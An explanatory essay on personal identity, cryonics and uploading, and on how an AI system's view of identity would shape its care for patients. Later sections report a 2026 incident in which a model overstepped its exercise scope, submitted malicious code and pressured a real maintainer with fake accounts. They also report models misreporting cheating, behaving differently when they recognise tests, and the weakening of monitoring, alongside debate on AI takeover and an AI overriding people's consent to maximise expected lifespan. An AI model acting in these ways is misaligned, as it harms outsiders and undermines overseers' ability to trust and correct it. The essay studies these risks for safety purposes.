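Some of this narrowing follows from the method. If the profiles contained no clue about anyone's view of identity, even a model with accurate figures for how the profession was divided would do best by guessing the most popular view, the psychological one, for every philosopher. Its answers would then have no variance. Shi and Haupt switched off the randomness in the models' outputs, so each model gave a single guess per profile. They suggest testing whether more randomness would restore some of the variety.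 The real philosophers also left 81% of the questions blank, which makes the comparison rougher.

Their most striking result about personal identity is harder to explain in this way. When GPT-5.1 imitated philosophers, specialising in the philosophy of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with accepting the *biological* view of identity (1 would be a perfect correlation). On average, four models assigned that view to these specialists 43 percentage points more often than to other philosophers. Among the real philosophers, the difference was 11 points and not statistically significant. That sample had fewer than five specialists, too few to show much, but the full 2020 survey reports no significant link either.

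The models seem to have matched the word "biology" with the word "biological". A philosopher who studies natural selection can still think she would go wherever her mind went. In the 2020 survey, 19% supported the biological view and 44% the psychological view, so unless her specialty were strongly linked to her view of identity, the psychological view would still be the best guess.

If the patient asked a model with these habits to explain the dispute over uploading, it might try to be fair and still present scientists and philosophers as holding the views their job titles suggest. Shi and Haupt's result is a reason to check such an account, although they didn't ask any model to describe the dispute, and a model might do that better than it imitates individuals.

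They also tried to correct the problem with training. They paired each of 3,434 answers from 226 philosophers with its opposite, so that if a philosopher had accepted a position, the paired answer rejected it. They then used direct preference optimisation to train Llama 3.1 8B, making the real answers more likely and the reversed ones less likely.

Afterwards, the model was better at reproducing how strongly answers to different questions go together. For example, real philosophers who think the mind is physical also tend to be atheists. The gap between the model's overall pattern of such links and the real one shrank by 60% on the measure Shi and Haupt used. But its answers to any one question became less varied. They measured this with entropy,

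H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the imitated philosophers who give answer i. Entropy is 0 if all of them give the same answer and 1 if they divide equally between two. The average fell from 0.662 to 0.605, and on 15 questions the trained model gave every philosopher the same answer.

Shi and Haupt suggest that there may have been too little data, that the model may have fitted the training examples too closely, or that this kind of training pushes a model towards a single "correct" position. They tested only one small model, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

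## People who are preserved or unconscious

An AI system can ask the ALS patient what she wants for as long as she can type. Once her brain is in storage, or if she falls into a coma first, someone else has to decide for her, and the decision depends partly on whether she still exists. Hospitals make such decisions for unconscious patients every day, but there is much less guidance for the several hundred people in storage, whom the law counts as dead.

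People often run together three questions about a preserved brain. Does the tissue still hold the structure that encoded her memories and character? Will anyone ever be able to revive her from it? And would the person who woke up be her? Let i be the chance that the information is there, r the chance of a successful revival if it is, and q, as before, the probability that the result is her. Her chance of coming back is then

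i × r × q

The p in the earlier arithmetic corresponds to i × r. Microscopes can provide evidence about i, but r depends on technology that nobody has built yet and on whether someone keeps the tissue cold until it exists. Even perfectly preserved tissue and perfect technology would not reduce the uncertainty about q.

### Legal death and information-theoretic death

Cryonics organisations wait until a doctor has declared the patient dead, because starting earlier could count as killing her. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law for US states, a person is dead after an irreversible end to either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. In *Cryonics, Survival, and the Irreversibility of Death* (Blog of the APA, 2024), the philosophers Adam Buben and Patrick Stokes explain why "irreversible" causes trouble. If a preserved man is dead and death can't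 be reversed, nobody will ever revive him. If somebody does revive him in 2200, it seems he was never dead. Whether he is alive today would then depend on what engineers build over the next two centuries, although being alive seems to be a fact about his body.

Buben and Stokes describe the philosopher David Hershenov's 2003 proposal to drop irreversibility from the definition of death and allow that a dead person could come back to life. Preserved people would then count as dead now, whatever happens later, and courts and hospitals could carry on as before. But an AI system that adopted this definition couldn't infer that nothing matters to the dead any more, because if a dead woman can come back, someone who destroys her brain takes that chance from her.

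The computer scientist Ralph Merkle defined death differently in *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992). A person has suffered information-theoretic death when the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that recovering them is impossible even in principle. Merkle gives cremation as an example in *Information-Theoretic Death*. He compares a preserved patient to a computer that has fallen from a seventh-floor window and no longer runs, although its disk still holds all its data. Someone can be legally dead without being dead in this sense. A court may declare a sailor dead while he is living on a desert island, and a doctor may pronounce a patient dead when her heart could be restarted but she had asked for it not to be.

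Merkle's definition avoids the problem about the year 2200 because what is possible in principle depends on the state of the brain and the laws of physics, not on whether anyone ever builds the machine. But his claim that a person "is not dead" if restoration is possible in principle is also a claim about identity. He supports it by saying that a digital description could capture a mind as an MP3 file captures a piece of music. Olson could agree that every memory in the preserved brain is recoverable and still maintain that the animal who had those memories has died.

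The essay *Does Personal Identity Survive Cryopreservation?* argues that we can tell when someone's identity is irretrievably lost without being able to define identity. On nearly every view except belief in a soul, a man whose ashes are in the sea has lost his identity for good. It doesn't follow that a person whose information survives has survived.

### Cold storage and chemical fixation

For cold storage, technicians replace the patient's blood with a solution containing antifreeze and cool her to −196 °C in liquid nitrogen. If the antifreeze is concentrated enough, the water in her tissue vitrifies, meaning it sets like glass instead of forming ice. Song and Dever, in *Brain Freeze*, calculate that at this temperature one second of ordinary chemical change takes 48 days. At that rate, a century in storage would allow about as much change as 13 minutes at normal temperature.

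Most of the damage happens before cooling takes effect. In the 1980s, the cryonics researchers Mike Darwin and Jerry Leaf varied the delay between stopping a cat's heart and starting the preservation procedure. A 30-minute delay extensively damaged the synapses. The damage was visible under an electron microscope even where the tissue looked healthy under a light microscope.

The pro-cryonics essay *Reading the Unreadable* describes a more hopeful result from a 2026 preprint by Greg Fahy and colleagues, who vitrified the brain of a 73-year-old man about seven hours after his legal death. Samples showed shrunken but largely intact cells and synapses, with no visible ice damage. The essay compares such brains to the Herculaneum scrolls, which Vesuvius charred in 79 AD and researchers have begun to read with X-ray scans and machine learning. Merkle had similarly compared the problem to code-breaking.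 Cryptanalysts can fill in missing letters because language is so regular, and he suggested that future engineers might fill in missing synapses in the same way.

The comparison with the scrolls is a reasonable argument that i may be higher than the damage suggests. It also shows why q needs a separate argument. Reading a scroll puts its text on a screen and leaves the charred papyrus as it was, which is enough because readers only want the text.

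Chemical fixation takes effect immediately. Aurelia Song, who co-wrote *Brain Freeze*, combined fixation with vitrification by perfusing the brain with fixative, slowly adding antifreeze, and then vitrifying it. Her pictures of rabbit and pig brains showed the synapses in fine detail. But nobody knows how to undo fixation, so most cryonics organisations avoided it.

Song and Dever describe two ways to judge whether preservation has worked when nobody can revive a patient. Darwin looked for steps that an animal could survive. His dogs ran around the laboratory after he had replaced their blood and cooled them to just above freezing. Hayworth, who argued for uploading in *Killed by bad philosophy*, wanted every synapse to be visible under the microscope and didn't mind if the cells were dead. Someone who thinks the patient is her brain has reason to prefer Darwin's test, while Hayworth's fits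 the psychological view. Song, who developed the combined method, shares Hayworth's standard.

We can't learn much about r from either test. The review *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics* notes that doctors would have to repair the damage from cold, lack of oxygen and toxic antifreeze, and then cure whatever killed the patient. It asks whether the result might be only a "healthy corpse". Storage can also fail. The first cryonics organisation to preserve anyone relied on relatives to pay for refrigeration, and all but one of its clients thawed when the relatives stopped paying.

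### What neuroscientists and physicians estimate

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including specialists in how brains store memories. The survey asked respondents to imagine that technicians had used Song's combined method on a laboratory animal and that everything had gone well. The table shows their answers alongside those from the survey of 334 US physicians.

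| Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | Would the brain hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | Median 41% |
| Neuroscientists | Could an emulation reproduce the original's memory-based behaviour, using only recordings from other animals? | Median 40% |
| Neuroscientists | Could it do so with recordings from the same animal's brain cells? | Median 62% |
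| Physicians | Is much of the information behind memory and personality still there, so that revival may be possible? | Median 25.5% |
| Physicians | Could preservation allow some form of revival? | 27.9% plausible, 47.0% implausible |

The first two rows measure different things, so they don't show that experts see a 40% chance that a preserved brain keeps its memories and could be emulated. A neuroscientist could be confident about decoding *some* memories, such as a mouse's route through a maze, and still think that most had been lost. Few respondents gave an answer near 41%, since the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

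The respondents seem to have disagreed mainly about whether structure is enough. While 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists mostly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons, only 45.6% agreed that anyone could, even in theory, read a memory from a static snapshot of a brain. Nearly half thought that reading a memory might also require recordings of the brain's changing activity. However, surgical patients keep their memories after cooling stops their brains' electrical activity, which counts against this view.

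Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists replied to the invitation, but it mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for preservation had no special reason to answer. The median for decoding was 30% among the specialists and 50% among the others, which was not a statistically significant difference. The same three people ran the survey of neuroscientists and the physician survey. All three work in cryonics, according to Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds*.

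The physicians' 25.5% is harder to interpret because the question combined i with part of r. A doctor who was sure that the information was intact but thought revival impossible would have had to give a low number. We also can't divide 25.5% by 41% to get r, because different people were answering different questions. Both surveys also assumed nearly ideal preservation, which few patients have had.

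Neither the survey of neuroscientists nor the survey of physicians asked about q. The neuroscientists were told to set philosophical consequences aside, and their survey defined an emulation by its behaviour, so a respondent could have answered 100% while believing that the emulation would be unconscious or somebody else. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that 23 of 1,487 comments from physicians questioned, unprompted, whether revival would restore the same person, however well the structure had been preserved.

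### What models say about preserved people

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of how models answer questions about preserved people. The closest evidence is a few polls on the AI Roundtable.

In Opper's poll on saving consciousness after death, all six models voted no, but none discussed tissue preserved before it decayed. Claude Opus 4.7 argued that the information in a dead brain is "rapidly and irreversibly destroyed", which is what preservation is meant to prevent. Kimi K2.6 said that continuity needs an uninterrupted flow of experience, a standard the cooled surgical patients would also fail.

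The same six models split three to three in Opper's *Do you believe that we will eventually find a way to make continuity*, which asked whether continuity after death would ever be possible. Opper labels the tie "Majority — No". Kimi K2.6, GLM 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus now voted yes, relying mostly on the gradual replacement of neurons. As Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out, someone whose neurons are replaced while she is alive hasn't died, so the method doesn't help anyone already in storage. Only GLM 5 mentioned cryonics. Gemini 3.1 Pro argued that gradual replacement would only mask the mind's "slow extinguishment", although in the poll about transferring consciousness it had suggested that replacing neurons one by one might move a mind.

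In Opper's *If cryogenic freezing becomes mainstream, should frozen people still accrue credit card interest*, five of six models voted no, and several compared the frozen debtor to a patient in a coma. GPT-5.4 proposed that lenders pause the interest and resume it "upon revival". Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model to vote yes, warned that people would otherwise run up debts, freeze themselves and wake a century later to repay almost nothing. Both models treated whoever wakes up as the person who borrowed the money. Yet in the two polls about death, they had argued that a reconstructed mind would be at best a replica, which would not obviously owe anything. They may have accepted the question's premise, or assumed that doctors would revive the original brain rather than copy it.

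Opper's *Was John Henry Williams made a right and ethical choice* concerns the baseball player Ted Williams, whose son had his body frozen. All six models condemned the son's decision, and four of them cited a will in which Williams asked for cremation. They discussed his wishes and his dignity but not whether he might still exist. If he might, cremation would have ended his last chance of revival. But a living patient may refuse treatment even when it is their last chance of survival, so the models could be right about the son's decision on any view of identity.

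A better test would describe the same preserved person to many models separately, calling her "remains" in some versions and a "patient" in others, and varying whether doctors would repair her brain or scan it. It would also give the models a practical task, such as deciding whether to spend money on her storage.

### Patients who might wake up

Doctors can compare a living patient to others who have recovered, but their judgments are still hard to check. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,391 people who were comatose after doctors restarted their hearts. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Thirty-eight experts reviewed those cases and thought that 913 of the patients, or 64%, had had some chance of recovery, but nobody can find out whether the experts were right. A forecast that a patient won't wake can come true because doctors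 act on it. Similarly, a family that cremates a body because revival seems impossible removes any chance of revival.

In Opper's *Live as a coma person or die and end suffering*, four models favoured ending life in a coma and two favoured continuing it. The four gave little value to a body without consciousness, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast cited the value of life itself and possible medical advances. The question's wording favoured death by linking it with the end of suffering, even though a patient who feels nothing doesn't suffer.

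An AI system also has to consider whether an unresponsive patient is actually unconscious. Lissak and Young discuss covert consciousness in their work on life-support decisions for patients with disorders of consciousness. Some patients who can't move have brain activity that shows they understand instructions. Lissak and Young also stress the family's religious and cultural outlook. Relatives who believe that the soul stays until the heart stops hold what philosophers call a further-fact view.

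Theories of identity differ on whether a person who has permanently lost consciousness still exists. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), which a BMJ blog post calls the leading English case, the judges allowed doctors to stop feeding a young man in a permanent vegetative state. Lack of oxygen had destroyed his cerebral cortex, but his brain stem still worked, and he was legally alive. Under Merkle's definition he had probably already died, while an animalist would agree with the law that he was alive.

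The judges concluded that continued treatment was not in Bland's interests, without needing to decide whether he still existed as a person. An animalist AI system could reach the same conclusion, so a patient's continued existence isn't by itself enough reason for the system to keep her alive.

### Earlier instructions and present wishes

When patients can't speak, doctors usually try to find out what they would have wanted. I.M. Matters (2008) describes a family meeting about a man whose partner recalled him saying that he would not want his life prolonged if he were severely and permanently disabled. His sister insisted that he deserved "every possible chance". Somebody then turned from her wishes to his, asking whether anything she knew about him suggested that he would say, "Please keep me alive". After a long hesitation, she burst into tears.

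Three models discussed a similar issue in Opper's *Should we follow a family only model* and agreed that families should not have sole authority. GPT-5.4 wrote that the patient's known values should guide the choice.

Dementia is harder because the patient can still express wishes. Suppose a retired teacher writes that doctors should not treat her infections if she stops recognising her children. Years later she no longer recognises them, but she enjoys music and her garden. She catches pneumonia and says she wants to get better.

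Someone who thinks a person lasts only while enough psychological connections remain might conclude that the teacher who wrote the directive no longer exists. If so, the directive is one person's instruction to let another die, and it should carry no more weight than a stranger's. On animalism, she is the same woman throughout, so the instruction is her own, but the doctors still have to decide which of her two wishes to follow. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that the earlier wish should prevail because it expresses what she thought would make her life as a whole go well. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that doctors should give priority to the patient's current interests. Someone who is certain that the teacher and the patient are the same person could hold either view.

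Preservation could produce a stranger version of this conflict. Suppose the ALS patient leaves written instructions that nobody may emulate her, but a technician does so anyway, and the emulation asks to keep running. On a psychological view that counts a scanned copy as the same person, she has changed her mind, as a patient may when withdrawing a refusal of treatment. On animalism, the technician has ignored her instructions and created a new person, and her instructions give nobody the right to end that person's life. Either way, if the emulation is conscious, an AI system that cared for both would have a strong reason not to switch it off.

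### Predicting what a patient would choose

In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed using a language model to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Developers would fine-tune the model on text by or about the patient, and doctors and relatives could consult its predictions. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die*, a news article, reports interest in such tools for patients with no next of kin. It also explains that these patients are hard to help because some, such as young people injured in accidents, may never have said what they would want.

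Developers could test such a tool by comparing its predictions with the actual choices of people who can still answer. That would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't show that the tool works for someone whose wishes have changed since she lost the ability to express them. For the retired teacher, a model trained on her old letters would predict what the woman who wrote them would say. Relying on it would mean taking Dworkin's side in his dispute with Dresser without arguing for it.

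Nobody seems to have tested such a tool on decisions about preservation or uploading. Few patients have written anything about whether they would survive a scan, so the prediction would depend heavily on the model's own leanings. Shi and Haupt found that models imitating individual philosophers gave much less varied answers than the philosophers themselves. A predictor with the same fault might attribute the most common view of identity to a patient whose own view was unusual. If the records don't show a patient's view, it would be safer for the tool to report that it can't make a prediction.

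### Preservation as an alternative to rushing AI

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, the first author of both surveys, argues that preservation could reduce the pressure to develop AI quickly. About 170,000 people die every day, and some leaders of AI companies say that AI may soon cure most diseases. If they are right, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of deaths, which seems like a reason to accept a large risk of catastrophe. He suggests that people who would otherwise die before the cures arrive could be preserved until then, giving developers time to make AI safe.

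He takes his example of the pressure from a model that Nick Bostrom published in February 2026. (Bostrom explores the arithmetic without recommending a policy.) Suppose you have 40 years left without superintelligent AI, and would live about 1,400 years if developers built it safely. If P is the chance that it kills everyone, rushing increases your expected lifespan when

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

that is, when P is below about 97%. Now add preservation. Suppose you could have your 40 years and then go into storage, with a chance i × r × q of coming back for another 1,400 years. The gamble is then worth taking only if

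P < 0.97 − (i × r × q)

If i × r is one quarter (an invented value) and q is 1, the largest acceptable risk falls to about 72%. If q is 0, it stays at 97%, and preservation gives you no reason to wait.

Zeleznikow-Johnston expects AI to help with uploading preserved patients, which seems easier to him than reversing ageing in a living body. His argument therefore depends on people surviving a destructive scan, or at least keeping what Parfit says matters in survival. If doctors could repair the original tissue instead, the argument would only require that a person goes where her brain goes. An animalist who believes that she ends when her body dies would still have just as much reason to hurry.

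The political effect would depend on what people believe about q. Someone who confidently expected to wake up from storage would feel less urgency even if that expectation was false. Anyone who wants to slow AI down therefore has a motive to overstate the chance of survival, but an AI system that cared for the patient should not exaggerate it to her.

Zeleznikow-Johnston himself doubts that fear of death is the companies' main motive. He thinks money and power are likelier motives, and that saving lives is a more acceptable reason to give in public. Preservation would also have to grow enormously to weaken that reason, since its organisations have preserved several hundred people in about sixty years. *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI* asks whether people should still plan to be preserved if AI might transform medicine within a few years. The ALS patient, who has perhaps six months,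 could not wait that long.

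## How a view of identity turns care into action

An AI system that cared for the ALS patient could think the scan would probably kill her and still urge her to have it, because the scan might offer so many years that even a small chance of surviving it would outweigh the few months she would give up. The system's actions would therefore depend on how it handled its doubts about her survival and whether it let her refuse.

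### How small a chance is enough

Suppose the scan and the emulation are certain to work, so that only q, the probability that the emulation is her, remains in doubt. The emulation would have 50 years of good life, and refusing the scan would leave her six months. A system that maximised her expected years would favour the scan when

q × 50 > 0.5

that is, when q is above 1%. For a healthy person with 40 years left and 1,000 on offer, the condition is q × 1,000 > 40, so the threshold is 4%. In general it is the years given up divided by the years on offer, and it falls as the technology promises more. At 10,000 years it would be 0.4%.

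Few people who take the question seriously are confident enough to put q that low. In the 2020 survey, 27.5% of philosophers favoured the view that people survive uploading, and a system that used this share as its probability would put q far above both thresholds. Even a system that was 95% sure the scan kills would calculate 50 expected years for the healthy person with the scan and 40 without it. It could honestly tell him that uploading would almost certainly kill him and still advise him to do it.

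This result depends on counting every extra year equally. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, the thresholds would rise to 10% for the patient and 20% for the healthy person, and the system that was 95% sure would advise both to refuse.

The calculation also treats doubt about identity like the risk of an operation, but the two differ when many people are involved. Suppose surgery gave each of a million healthy people with 40 years left a separate 5% chance of living another 1,000 years. About 50,000 would survive. Whether people survive scanning, however, presumably has the same answer for everyone, if it has a definite answer at all. At q = 5%, the system would have a 95% chance of killing all million people and a 5% chance of saving them all. Both gambles give an expected 50 million years of life, but most people would think the second far worse.

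Surgeons who lost 95 of their first 100 patients would stop operating. The system would get no such warning, because the emulations would say they had survived even if the original people had died.

This arithmetic gives no reason to think that a person who ends their life will continue elsewhere. Without a scan or a preserved brain, the chance of revival is zero on any view that ties survival to a mind, a brain or a body. The further-fact view leaves open what happens to souls, but it provides no evidence that would justify telling anyone that death leads to another existence. An AI system that cared about someone considering suicide in the hope of continuing elsewhere would not describe death that way, and would help them reach people who could keep them safe.

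### People who think the scan is death

Suppose 100 people each have 40 years left to live. 30 of them think they would survive a scan, and the other 70 think it would kill them. Suppose also that the system puts q at 5% and that each emulation would live 1,000 years.

| Policy | Expected years, by the system's reckoning | Deaths if the scan kills |
|---|---|---|
| Scan nobody | 4,000 | 0 |
| Scan everyone | 5,000 | 100 |
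| Scan only those who agree | 4,300 | 30 |

A system that cared only about the total would scan everyone, including the 70 who objected. It could do this without hostility. It would regard their objection as a mistake that took ten expected years from each of them, and might treat it as a parent treats a child's fear of a vaccination.

A consent rule prevents this and ensures that nobody has to die because of a theory they reject. By the system's own estimate, though, following the rule means losing 700 expected years. If the system instead weighed consent against other goods, and counted overriding a refusal as a loss of five years, it would still scan the objectors because it expects to gain ten years for each. The rule protects them only if the system must follow it however large the gain seems.

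Even then the system would have a reason to change people's minds. Each person it persuaded would add ten years to its total, and as Carlsmith pointed out, the wording of a question can determine how people answer. The system could ask people whether they wanted to "wake up in a computer", ask again every week, or neglect the hospitals that made ordinary life bearable. A useful consent rule would therefore have to cover how the system asks and what alternatives it leaves open. It would also have to specify whether people must actually agree, or whether the system may rely on a prediction that they would agree after thinking about it for longer.

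### Whether slight care would save anyone

The difference between actual and predicted consent comes up in a debate about AI systems taking control from humans. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers what would happen if misaligned AIs, which act against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half the people alive would die and that there is a 25% chance that everyone would. He describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

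Greenblatt thinks many people might survive because keeping them alive would take few of the AIs' resources. If the AIs paused their industrial expansion to put people in shelters, the delay would probably be less than a month. He estimates that this would use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, and that keeping people only as uploads might use about a trillionth. Very slight care could therefore be enough. He puts the chance that the AIs would have some small motive to spare humans at 85%, either because they cared a little themselves or because others, such as aliens, would give them something in return. He gives a 20% chance that this motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that the AIs would have a sufficient motive. Slight care would protect people much less if killing them helped the AIs win power.

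Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had made a similar argument in a comment on Nate Soares's earlier post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He wrote that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend much more than that on avoiding harm to strangers or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Soares, who regards the whole topic as a tangent, gave Greenblatt two answers. First, an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and the people who now exist probably wouldn't be what best satisfied them. Second, he thought the suggestion that AIs might keep copies of people and sell them to aliens was too specific to be likely, and he expected most versions of it to include a step that most people would call death. He asked what we should say if the AI sold several copies of you, if a copy first ran billions of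 years later in an alien zoo, or if the aliens altered your mind before restoring you.

In the comments on his earlier post, Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them. But he saw no plausible future in which humanity avoids something he counts "pretty squarely as 'death'", such as a fire that consumes everybody's bodies. On a psychological view that accepts scanning, people whose brain states the AI had saved could survive that fire, while on animalism they could not. Soares doesn't argue for either view. He says people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers, and that he should be able to do the same without mentioning every exotic way someone might come back.

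Greenblatt's estimates depend partly on what he counts as death. He counts uploading someone without consent if she would object on reflection, but not uploads that people agree to or would accept on reflection. One commenter on the LessWrong version of his post thought an AI might reasonably decide that it knew what people would want after a month's thought, and upload them without waiting. The commenter also imagined an AI that manoeuvred people into choosing between death, an ordinary life, and life as an upload at perhaps a thousand times the standard of living. Most people would choose the upload, but the commenter called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best".

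Greenblatt was surprised that so much should depend on whether such uploads count as deaths. He replied that the main downside for the AI would be a short delay while it gathered people up, whether to shelter them or to scan them. An AI with even a little respect for people's preferences would avoid uploading those who consider it death, unless it had no better option.

That is a good reply if the AI cares for people by respecting what they want. But an AI that cares by maximising their expected years would see an objection as a mistake to work around, and would become more insistent the more it cared. We therefore can't tell from Greenblatt's figures for how much an AI would care whether it would leave objectors alone.

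### Care that misses its target

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that giving an AI some human values is very different from giving it all of them with a low weight (*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). For example, an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might make people repeat the same "best" day forever.

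They then suppose that an AI has billions of preferences, including a small one for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. Or it might save matter by digitising everyone's brain and leaving the uploads alone in a simulation, where the first ones to gain control of their surroundings would be dictators until the stars died out. The AI's other preferences would also interfere. Just as people who want to preserve nature might still like to remove its more agonising parasites, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to edit them.

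Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations and don't predict any of them. The future with digitised brains would be terrible even if every upload were the original person, so giving an AI the right theory of identity would not be enough to make its care safe.

An AI with good aims could still fail people if its theory of identity were wrong. It might want people to live long, free and happy lives, and be mistaken only about which future beings are those people. Its developers would have trouble noticing this from its everyday behaviour, because an animalist and a psychological theorist would care for a patient with pneumonia in the same way. The error would first show when the theories called for different actions, for example if someone built a scanner that could copy a person's mind.

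Greenblatt disagrees that the target is so hard to hit. In the comments on his post, he points out that humans give some weight to what other existing beings want, even though respect for others' preferences is also a narrow target among all the things a mind could care about. A commenter replied that humans are a single example and that minds with a different origin may not share this trait, but the question is unsettled because nobody has a second example.

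Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in principle "do what we mean" without a complete list of human values, though they think today's methods are nowhere near good enough to build one. Even that AI would have trouble with the ALS patient's question. If it asked people what they meant by keeping someone alive, they would disagree about uploads, and it would need some way to act in the meantime.

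### What would count as human extinction

Disagreement about what a person is also affects which events count as the end of humanity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli notes that writers on existential risk rarely define "humanity" or "us". Nick Bostrom, for example, describes such a risk as one that threatens the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Sauchelli assumes that "humanity" and "us" refer to the same beings, and asks what those beings would have to be.

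Many of these writers would not count it as extinction if our descendants evolved into a new species that still read our books and spoke our languages, so "us" can't simply mean *Homo sapiens*. Sauchelli therefore defines a broader property, H, which belongs to *Homo sapiens* and to any biological organisms suitably related to us. On many versions of the psychological view, we could exist without H. If everyone's mind continued in a computer, nothing with H would be left, but on these views nobody would have died. Transhumanists who hope to become uploads therefore can't consistently define human extinction as the loss of everything with H.

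Animalists face the opposite problem. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage forces people to replace everything except their upper brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. They would go on thinking, and might later return to biological bodies. An animalist would have to call this extinction, because the original organisms would be gone. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, and suggests a psychological view would suit them better.

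On that view, continuity of memory keeps us in existence, so an event that broke the causal chains behind everyone's memories would also count as an existential risk, even if no one was physically harmed. On some versions of the view, an AI with the right kind of consciousness and mental life might itself be one of us, so we would not necessarily be extinct in a future containing only such AIs. Sauchelli doubts that current kinds of AI qualify, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have consciousness like ours.

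The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that humanity and "us" are the same. Humanity has outlived every past generation, so it can continue when all its present members die. If a machine replaced everyone tonight with exact biological duplicates, an animalist would say that eight billion people had died, but *Homo sapiens* would still exist. We can use a theory of personal identity to work out how many people an event kills, but we also need an account of what a species or a civilisation is before we can say whether humanity survived.

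The table shows how the theories apply to individuals in four imagined cases of destructive scanning. The psychological column is based on the assumption that a faithful scan is the right kind of cause.

| What AIs do to everyone | Greenblatt's definition | Psychological view | Animalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload them with informed consent | Nobody dies | Everyone survives | Everyone dies |
| Upload them without asking, though they would accept it on reflection | Nobody dies | Everyone survives | Everyone dies |
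| Upload them without asking, and they would object on reflection | Everyone dies | Everyone survives, against their will | Everyone dies |
| Scan them, then never run the scans | Everyone dies | Their minds are stored but never active again | Everyone dies |

Greenblatt's definition differs from both theories because he wants to count outcomes that are about as bad as death. This is reasonable for estimating how badly a takeover would go, but it doesn't settle whether the patient would survive the scan. If animalism is true, the scan would kill her even if she chose it. If the psychological view is true, she would survive even a forced scan, though forcing her would still wrong her.

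### When a model's conduct contradicts its answer

Unlike the imagined systems discussed so far, real models may not act on their beliefs. The best recent evidence for this comes from a security incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in an exercise. The model had access to the real internet, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

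In the worst run, the AI system submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It called the people it was targeting "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model had simply misunderstood the situation. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

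After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it kept attacking in every observed run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

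The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how this happens. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards finishing the task, but they lacked the information about training to confirm it. Anthropic found similarly biased reasoning when it investigated other incidents involving its models.

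Mythos 5 wrongly answered a question similar to those about personal identity: whether it was dealing with a person whose interests counted. Evidence could have corrected that mistake, but no evidence could show a model that it had chosen the wrong theory of identity. A model with a task to finish would therefore find it easier to reason its way to a convenient answer. If a storage company asked it to cut costs, it might conclude that preserved people are already dead. If a firm that sold scans gave it a sales target, it might conclude that customers survive. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity tasks and say they have no evidence about other situations, so this is a risk to test for rather than an observed behavior.

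UK AISI also tested models for cheating, which means pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it tested attempted to cheat, and models didn't reliably admit it when asked, so asking them afterwards what they did can't replace watching them.

### Tests that models recognise

To see whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios with similar temptations. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5.5, a later model from Anthropic, in none. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a suspicion Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs. They may therefore be better at respecting limits, or just better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated,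 so it might act differently if it thought they were real.

Besides testing a model, developers can have another model review its actions and written reasoning while it works. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's pre-release tests, several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

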